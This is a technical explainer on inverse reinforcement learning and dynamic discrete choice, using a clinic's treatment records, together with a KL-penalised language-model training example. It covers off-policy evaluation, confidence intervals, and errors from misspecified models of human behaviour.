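| Reading the endogenous reward from existing logits | No |
| Further training with the endogenous reward | Yes |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues' main version of IQ-Learn | No |
| Their version with generated text | Yes |
| Both algorithms of Li, Li and colleagues | Yes |
| Further training with Li, Vu and colleagues' token reward | Yes, after fixing the reward |

Generating a sentence is much less risky than trying a drug on a patient, because the transitions are known and the text can stay on the researchers' computers. But nobody judges the generated sentences in these experiments, so generating them adds no human evidence about which sentences are good.

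### The penalty for leaving the original model

When researchers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, π₀. The new policy π maximises

E[r] − κ · E[log π(answer | prompt) − log π₀(answer | prompt)]

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and both averages are over answers from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. If the original model gives an answer a probability p, always giving that answer costs κ · log(1/p). The penalty therefore discourages text that the original model rarely writes, much as DCPPO's Γ discourages treatments that the physician rarely chose. Both keep the planner away from places where a mistaken reward could look attractive.

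Unlike DCPPO's uncertainty factor, the divergence penalty does not account for the amount of data. Suppose a writer chose one option in 1 per cent of cases. DCPPO's uncertainty factor for that option is 0.71 with 100 records and 0.01 with a million. The divergence penalty for always choosing it is 4.6κ in both cases, because the option's probability is the same. The penalty is also zero whenever the new model copies the original, even for a prompt unlike anything in the training text. It therefore does not bound the error in the reward, and the penalised total is not a lower bound on the true total.

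The penalty can even keep some probability on answers that never appear in the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, to which the reference model assigns equal probability. Only the third appears in the demonstrations, so ordinary training gives it all the probability. With the penalty, and a reward advantage for the third answer equal to κ, that answer gets 58 per cent and each unseen answer keeps 21 per cent. This is sensible if the reference model's probabilities for the unseen answers are informative, but it relies on trusting that model, whereas pessimism would rate those answers lower for lack of evidence.

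The penalty can't provide an independent check on the endogenous reward, because both come from the same model. If the reward is undiscounted, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer | prompt)^(1 + 1/κ). Li, Xu and colleagues used κ = 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. If training reached this optimum, an answer that was 10 per cent more likely than its rival would become about 15,000 times as likely as its rival, though their discounted score would change the exact figure. This helps when the model's most probable answer is right, but if that answer is a common misconception, training makes the model repeat it almost every time. A larger κ only weakens the effect. Li, Xu and colleagues recognise that a model could reward itself for errors it learned from its data, and suggest correcting it with occasional feedback from people or from fixed rules.

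## Checking the result, and people who do not fit the model

An analyst with a clinic's record can't run the learned policy, and the record contains no rewards to score it with. Researchers who train a language model, by contrast, can ask people to judge some of its answers. The analyst can still check the policy in several ways before anyone follows it.

### Testing the fitted choices

The easiest check is to predict treatment choices for patients the analyst left out of the fit, or preferably for whole clinics left out. This can expose missing features, but it can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because they predict the same choices. It also can't refute the softmax model. If each combination of chart and treatment has its own free value, the softmax formula can reproduce any set of positive probabilities, so a perfect fit is guaranteed and isn't evidence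 for the model.

The data can contradict the model only if the analyst imposes extra restrictions. If the analyst believes that the physician's aims stayed the same throughout treatment, the reward recovered from visits one to four should match the one from visits five to eight. The analyst can also start from the first charts of the held-out patients, simulate the fitted physician's decisions with the estimated transition probabilities, and compare the simulated charts at visit eight with the real ones. If the simulated patients do much better than the real ones, the chart probably omits something that affects patients' health.

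Rawat and Rust cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the error in the values, so a small Bellman error is weak evidence that the values are accurate. In a process that never ends, adding a constant C to every state value changes the Bellman error by only (1 − γ)C. At γ = 0.99, shifting every value by 10 changes it by only 0.1. A constant shift does not affect the choice of policy, but errors that vary slowly from state to state are hard to detect for the same reason.

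### Estimating the policy's return from the record

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do using decisions made under another. The simplest version reweights whole trajectories. At each visit, the analyst divides the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy by its probability under the physician's, then multiplies these ratios across visits to get the patient's weight. Suppose that at each of eight visits the new policy always picks one particular treatment, and the physician picks the same one half the time. Only about one patient in 256 receives the policy's treatment at every visit, and that patient counts 256 times. With 1,000 patients, the estimate depends on about four of them.

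Weighting single decisions wastes less data. Each decision's weight is how often the policy would produce that chart and treatment together, divided by how often they occur together in the record. If a chart makes up 5 per cent of the record but would make up 40 per cent under the policy, and the physician gave the policy's treatment there half the time, each decision to give that treatment has a weight of 16. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, liken this to the inverse-propensity weights of causal inference. A chart that never occurs in the record gets no weight, so the record must include the charts and treatments the policy would produce. The alternative is to fit the policy's values by repeated regression, which always produces an estimate but extrapolates where the data are missing.

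Ordinary off-policy evaluation uses recorded rewards. Here the analyst has to use the recovered rewards, so any error in them affects the policy's score as well as the policy itself, as it did in the small problem with the wrong γ. An outcome that needs no inferred reward, such as the number of strokes or the blood pressure at the last visit, is therefore worth evaluating too. If the policy increases the total recovered reward but also the predicted number of strokes, a doctor should ask why.

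### Confidence intervals when nobody recorded the reward

van der Laan and colleagues start from the reward that seemed useless earlier, log π_b(a | s), where π_b is the physician's own policy. It differs from her true reward only by shaping, which changes every policy's discounted total by the same amount. The difference in value between any two policies comes out right without an anchor, provided the transition probabilities are the recorded ones and the analyst discounts with the person's own γ.

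The analyst could estimate log π_b, compute the policy's value from it and stop there. This plug-in estimate carries over any bias from the machine-learning methods that produced its ingredients. The paper's estimator adds two corrections. For a policy π fixed in advance, it is the sum of

- the average of V̂(s₁) over the first charts
- the average of w(s, a) · [log π̂_b(a | s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)] over the recorded decisions
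- the average of w(s, a) − ρ̂(s) over the recorded decisions.

Here ρ̂(s) is the ratio of how often π would reach s, with later visits discounted, to how often s appears in the record, and w(s, a) = ρ̂(s) π(a | s)/π̂_b(a | s). The second line corrects errors in the fitted values, since the bracket averages zero if Q̂ is right. The third line corrects errors in the estimated choice probabilities. In a given state, π(a | s)/π̂_b(a | s) − 1 averages Σ π(a | s)[π_b(a | s)/π̂_b(a | s) − 1], which is close to the average error in log π̂_b when errors are small.

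For example, suppose that at a single decision the physician raises the dose 75 per cent of the time, the fitted model estimates 70 per cent, and the policy always raises it. The plug-in value is log 0.70 = −0.357, and the true value is log 0.75 = −0.288. The correction adds 0.75/0.70 − 1 = 0.071, which brings the estimate to −0.285. The correction works less well for rare treatments. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent and the model predicts 0.4 per cent, it removes only about half of the error of 1.39.

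The theorem therefore requires every treatment's probability to stay above a fixed floor in every state. The analyst must also fit the ingredients on separate patients, and the errors in log π̂_b must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). For the other ingredients, the conditions mostly concern products of errors, so a good estimate of one can make up for an estimate of another that converges slowly. The final estimate is then approximately normal, and its variance in large samples is as low as the model permits.

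van der Laan and colleagues checked the intervals in simulations with two continuous state variables, four actions and 300 repetitions per row. The second target is the value of a person who reoptimises under a changed set of options.

| Target | Trajectories | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
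| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Reoptimised policy | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Reoptimised policy | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Reoptimised policy | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the plug-in bias grew with more data, so a larger record does not remove the need for the correction. The intervals were somewhat too narrow with fewer than 10,000 trajectories, which is more than most clinics have. The simulated people also followed the softmax model exactly.

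DCPPO doesn't quite fit this theory. Its planner does not discount, so the anchor-free comparison is available only if γ = 1. The paper's version for evaluating policies at a different discount factor needs a normalisation, such as a known anchor reward. The theory also assumes a process that never ends and choice rules that stay the same over time, and the paper leaves finite horizons to future work. Because a planner picks a policy that looks good in the data, the analyst should plan with one half of the patients and compute the interval from the other half.

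### Two records of real people

The same paper reanalyses two older studies. The first, by Gilleskie, follows employed people through episodes of acute illness, when they choose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The reconstructed data cover 731 episodes and 5,356 person-days from a 1987 American survey, and the question is what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. The second, by Hotz and Miller, concerns contraception and covers 2,104 couples and 10,441 couple-years. The question there is what would happen without sterilisation.

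| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness: change in value from the ban | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Illness: reward for staying home, no doctor | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Illness: reward for staying home, seeing a doctor | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| Contraception: change in value from the ban | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The two middle rows give rewards on the first day of illness, with working and not seeing a doctor as the anchor. These rewards depend heavily on γ. At γ = 0.90 the interval for staying home runs from −0.08 to 0.43, so the data don't establish that people prefer it to working. At γ = 0.99 it runs from 0.35 to 1.37. The changes in value, which need no anchor, barely depend on γ, so a conclusion about a policy can be much firmer than one about what people want.

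Taken at face value, though, the first row implies that sick people are better off when they can't see a doctor. It does so because these values leave out the private shock or, in the other account, the bonus for randomness. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0, banning the worse action raises a softmax chooser's average from 0.73 to 1. With the shock included, the ban lowers her value from 1.31 to 1.00, and no ban can raise it. The positive figures are gains only if the visits were mistakes. If people went because of a symptom the survey did not record, the ban hurts them.

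The predicted effects on behaviour are easier to interpret. The ban reduces discounted doctor visits by about 0.22 per episode, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.20 at γ = 0.90, and Gilleskie had also found a substantial fall. Removing sterilisation barely changes the number of births (−0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006), mainly because couples switch to temporary contraception. Some of that pattern comes from the softmax formula, which divides a removed option's probability among the remaining options in proportion to how often people already chose them, apart from changes in future values. Couples who wanted sterilisation might behave differently. Both bans were hypothetical, so there are no real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

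### Varying γ, the anchor and β

The likelihood in step one doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, the anchor's reward or β, so the analyst only has to fit it once. Five values of γ, three assumptions about the anchor and four values of β give 60 combinations, and the analyst repeats only steps two and three for each. The useful output is a list of the charts whose recommended treatment changes, and what changed it. More records would help if the recommendation depends on β, but more records of the same kind won't help if it depends on γ or the anchor.

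Rerunning the analysis with different assumed rewards for the anchor can be falsely reassuring. Changing that reward is a form of shaping, so apart from the effect of penalties, it matters only when the planner discounts differently from the person or the conditions change. Suppose the analyst assumes that keeping the dose at a dangerous chart at the last visit has a reward of zero, when the true reward is −0.5. Every reward at that chart is then too high by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the reward for the treatment that leads there is too low by 0.45, so an undiscounted planner overvalues that path by only 0.05. With γ = 0, the treatment's reward has no offsetting error, so the planner overvalues the path by the full 0.5.

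### Predicting what happens after a change

Shaped rewards lead to different predictions once the transition probabilities change, so a real change is the strongest test available. Suppose two assumptions about the anchor imply values for the dangerous chart that differ by 0.5, and a new formulation lowers one treatment's risk of leading to that chart from 60 to 10 per cent. At γ = 0.9, the two predicted shifts in the log-odds differ by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, or nearly 6 percentage points when the odds are close to even. With 1,000 choices after the change, that difference is about three and a half standard errors. The test requires that the physician knows about the lower risk and that her aims stay the same.

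In their survey, Rawat and Rust describe two studies of this kind, in which the change came from a field experiment. Todd and Wolpin, and later Lee and colleagues studying serial fiction, estimated a model on the control group alone and then predicted how the treatment group would behave. Rawat and Rust call both predictions accurate but don't say how large the errors were. Zhuang and colleagues likewise report that rewards learned from drivers guided a driving policy in situations that did not appear in training.

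The better-known results for taxi routes and Google Maps come from easier tests. The Pittsburgh taxi model predicted held-out routes on the same streets. The Google Maps study measured the quality of recommended routes, which is closer to what a planner needs, but transitions on roads are simple to model. Rawat and Rust similarly attribute the success of a Shanghai taxi study to the fact that a turn leads to a known street and the aim was only to match the recorded trips. Medical treatment is harder because its effects are uncertain and an analyst may hope to outperform the physician.

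### Wrong beliefs

The checks so far mostly rely on the human model being correct. The simulated robots in the earlier experiments fit the model well because of how they were trained. But Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data synthesised from the standard models.

Step two uses the outcomes in the record to calculate what the physician expected, so it assumes that her beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose that at the seventh visit neither of two treatments has an immediate reward, a good chart at the last visit is worth 1 more than a bad one, and γ = 1. A new drug leads to a good chart 40 per cent of the time and keeping the dose does so 50 per cent of the time, but the physician believes that the figure for the drug is 90 per cent. Her log-odds of choosing the drug are 0.4, so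 she chooses it for 60 per cent of patients.

In the recorded data, the drug's effect is −0.1. Step two explains the physician's choices by assigning the drug a reward of 0.5. Step three adds the two figures, which gives her own figure of 0.4, and prescribes the drug for everybody. The share of good charts falls to 40 per cent, from 44 per cent under the physician. It would have been 50 per cent if she had never used the drug. The method treats her mistake as a preference and removes the randomness in her choices that had limited the harm.

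Choices alone can't separate beliefs from rewards. With 50 charts and three treatments, there are only 100 independent choice probabilities at a visit, but about 7,500 possible beliefs about what follows. Either the beliefs or the rewards therefore have to be known from another source. In professional tennis the reward is fairly clear, because a server wants to win the game. According to Rawat and Rust's survey, Anderson and colleagues used this to infer what servers believe about where to aim, and argue that distorted beliefs explain the servers' suboptimal play. Mu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from laboratory experiments in which people departed from Bayes' rule. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on distinguishing distorted beliefs from an inability to optimise.

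In the clinic example, an analyst can ask the physician what she expects from each treatment. If the analyst uses her stated probabilities in step two and the recorded ones in step three, the drug's reward becomes zero and the planner correctly keeps the dose. If nobody can ask her, the publication of a trial may help, because a sudden shift in her choices with no change in how patients respond would suggest that her beliefs explain those choices.

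Hoiles and colleagues, also cited by Rawat and Rust, take a related approach that allows for limited attention. They model people who incur an information cost when they learn about the state before choosing. The approach recovers both the reward and the information cost, and they tested whether comments on YouTube fit the model.

### Inconsistent discounting and habits

A constant γ implies that people discount next month relative to today as much as they discount the thirteenth month relative to the twelfth, but many people are more impatient when one of the rewards is immediate. Suppose someone gives every future reward half the weight of a present one, but does not discount one future visit relative to another. Offered 1 now or 1.5 at the next visit, she compares 1 with 0.75 and leans towards taking the 1. If both rewards are delayed by one more visit, she compares 0.5 with 0.75 and leans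 towards waiting for the 1.5. A constant γ would have to be below two thirds to fit the first choice and above two thirds to fit the second.

Setting γ = 0.5 explains the first choice perfectly. For the second, it implies log-odds of 0.125 in favour of the earlier reward, but the person choosing favours the later one by 0.25. In the model, the difference of 0.375 appears as a preference for whatever action involves waiting. One sign of this pattern in a record is that people postpone their plans, as when a physician schedules a dose increase for the next visit and then puts it off again. Another is that decisions with short delays suggest a different γ from decisions with long ones. Even a correct model does not determine which of the two preferences the planner should serve.

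Habits can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. Suppose raising the dose is worth 1 more than keeping the dose from the last visit. The physician renews the old prescription without thinking at 60 per cent of visits and follows the softmax model at the others, so she raises the dose at 29 per cent of visits. The log-odds of raising it are −0.88, so the planner scores keeping the dose higher.

Patients who have just transferred from another doctor are a natural comparison with her regular patients, because she has to read the new patients' charts properly. If she raises the dose for 73 per cent of the new patients but only 29 per cent of regular patients with identical charts, habit is a likely cause. A real drawback to changing the dose could produce a similar difference if it applied only to established patients, and in that case her reluctance belongs in the reward.

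### Several people in one record

Clinics often pool the decisions of several physicians, which makes strong preferences look like noise. If one physician values raising the dose 4 more than keeping it, and another values the two equally, the first raises it 98 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The pooled rate is 74 per cent, which implies a difference in value of 1.05, although the average of the two physicians' differences is 2.

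Fitting one reward to a mixed group also distorts rewards at later states, because the people who reach those states differ from the group as a whole. Suppose that in the small problem half the people value the harvest at 2 and prepare 80 per cent of the time, and the other half value it at 0 and prepare 20 per cent of the time. Those who reach the harvest are mostly the first kind, and the recovered reward is 1.42. The average over everybody is 1, so a policy that makes everyone prepare will do worse than the recovered reward predicts.

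If the record identifies who made each decision, adding that to the model and checking the held-out likelihood will usually reveal the problem. Rawat and Rust note that Lee and colleagues allowed for differences between readers that their data did not record. Van der Laan and colleagues cluster their intervals by trajectory, which accounts for the similarity among one person's decisions but doesn't remove the bias from averaging over people.

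An analyst may find that the previous treatment predicts the present one even among patients with identical charts. This can happen because physicians have habits, because the data pool physicians with different preferences, or because a physician saw something that the chart omits. A drug shortage can help distinguish these causes. After it ends, a physician with a habit tends to stay with the substitute, while one with a settled preference returns to her old choice. If she returns to it for only some patients with the same chart, she probably knows something about them that the chart doesn't record.

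### Information the person had and the record lacks

Hidden information distorts estimates of treatment effects as well as estimates of the reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates this with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner trained on data without dates may estimate that higher prices increase sales. The holiday is a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data.

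Suppose half of the patients with identical chart entries are frail. The physician can see who is frail, but the charts don't contain this information.

| Patients | Good next chart if dose raised | Good next chart if dose kept | How often she raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Frail | 50% | 60% | 10% |

Raising every patient's dose would give 70 per cent of them a good next chart, and so would leaving every dose unchanged. Raising looks 24 points better in the record, where 86 per cent of the patients whose dose the physician raised have a good next chart, against 62 per cent of the others. She achieves 74 per cent overall because she can tell the patients apart, and no policy that uses only this chart can match her.

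She raises the dose for half of the patients, so step one assigns the two treatments equal value. If a good chart is worth 1 more than a bad one and γ = 1, step two assigns her a dislike of 0.24 for raising the dose. With a lower γ, the inferred dislike is smaller, and the undiscounted planner raises the dose for everybody, with an expected result of 86 per cent.

Economists would look for an instrumental variable, which affects the action and influences the outcome only through that action. In Shao's example this is the price of fuel, which changes ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly. In the clinic it might be a shortage of the stronger tablets. If the shortage halves how often the physician raises the dose in both groups, the overall share of patients whose dose is raised falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the share with good charts falls from 74 to 72 per cent. Dividing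 the 2-point fall by the 25-point fall gives an effect of 8 percentage points. This estimate is far from the misleading 24, and it applies to the patients whose treatment the shortage changed, nine tenths of whom are robust.

If there is no instrument, a more modest aim is to match the expert. Shao's thesis studies imitation when the expert can see some of the hidden variables, and argues for a policy that uses the patient's history. For example, a patient whose dose the physician left unchanged last time, despite high blood pressure, is probably frail. The history also contains noise that misleads a simple imitator, so the thesis develops an estimator to deal with it. Matching the physician is a weaker goal than DCPPO's, but here it would give better results than DCPPO does.

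The softmax model allows for private information, but only as shocks that are independent from one visit to the next. Frailty persists across visits, so it violates this assumption. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that it is made for computational convenience. Some methods relax it, but many of them are slow.

### How much damage a wrong human model can do

Skalse and Abate asked in 2022 how far a person may depart from a standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. In a later, quantitative version, they call a model robust to a given departure if every reward that could be inferred with it from the person's real behaviour lies within a distance ε of the true one. They also require that the person never does anything the model rules out. The softmax model with unrestricted rewards rules out almost nothing, so it can fit behaviour that reflects habits, false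 beliefs or data pooled from several physicians, with no sign that anything is wrong.

They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had more mixed results in 2022. They found that small biases can be harmful if they occur in the worst places, but that under some conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Many of their results require the likelihood to be strongly log-concave, meaning it has a sharply curved peak. If the curvature is at least c and the wrong model changes the slope by g, the peak moves by at most g/c.

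With two actions, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. Suppose a quirk in someone's behaviour raises p by half a percentage point. The inferred difference in value between the actions changes by 0.02 if p was 50 per cent, but by 0.56 if p was 0.67 per cent. A slightly wrong model of the person therefore causes the largest errors in inferred value for rare choices, which also need the most data in step one.

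Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds, and that they assume a single best-fitting reward when there are usually many. An anchor or a formula for the reward removes much of the second difficulty. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring errors by the plain distance between two rewards. If raising the dose is better by 0.01 under the true reward but worse by 0.01 under the estimate, the two rewards are very close but lead to opposite treatments. Skalse and Abate instead remove the shaping from each reward and rescale it to a standard length before comparing, which gives this pair the largest possible distance. But the wrong treatment is only 0.01 worse for the patient. The plain distance is the better guide to the loss when planning in the same clinic with rewards on a fixed scale, while their measure suits a reward whose scale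 is unknown.

The problem remains if we learn the human model from the same record, because the softmax formula gives the same probabilities when we reverse the sign of every value and assume that the person prefers bad outcomes. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve such ambiguities. They also mention work by Freedman and colleagues on the narrower mistake of assuming the wrong set of options for the person, which can be catastrophic in some cases.

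### Why Γ does not cover these errors

Let r̄ be the reward that step two would recover from an unlimited record, and let b = r̄ − r be its error. With a perfect human model, b is zero. The proof in step three shows that the learned policy π̂ does nearly as well as any other policy under r̄. To compare it with the optimal policy under the true reward r, we have to take out b for both of them. Clipping aside, the bound on the suboptimality becomes

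2 Σₕ E*[Γₕ] + Σₕ (E_π̂[bₕ] − E*[bₕ])

where E* and E_π̂ average over what happens under the optimal and the learned policy. The first sum shrinks as the record grows, and the second does not. It is zero if b is the same for every chart and treatment, and at most 2HB if b never exceeds B in size. With eight visits and B = 0.1, that is a possible loss of 1.6 out of 8.

The planner also tends to make the second sum large, because it searches for treatments with a high recovered reward, and these often have a high b. In the habit example, the model's estimate of the difference between raising and keeping the dose is off by 1.88. With β = λ = 1, the penalty for keeping the dose is about 0.10 after 100 records and 0.01 after 10,000, so with more records the planner favors the wrong treatment more strongly.

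An analyst could add B to every penalty. The planner's total would again be a lower bound on what the policy achieves, but the recommendation would not change because every treatment would lose the same amount. The recommendation can change only if the extra penalty is larger for some treatments than for others, and to set such a penalty the analyst has to know where the model of the physician is wrong.
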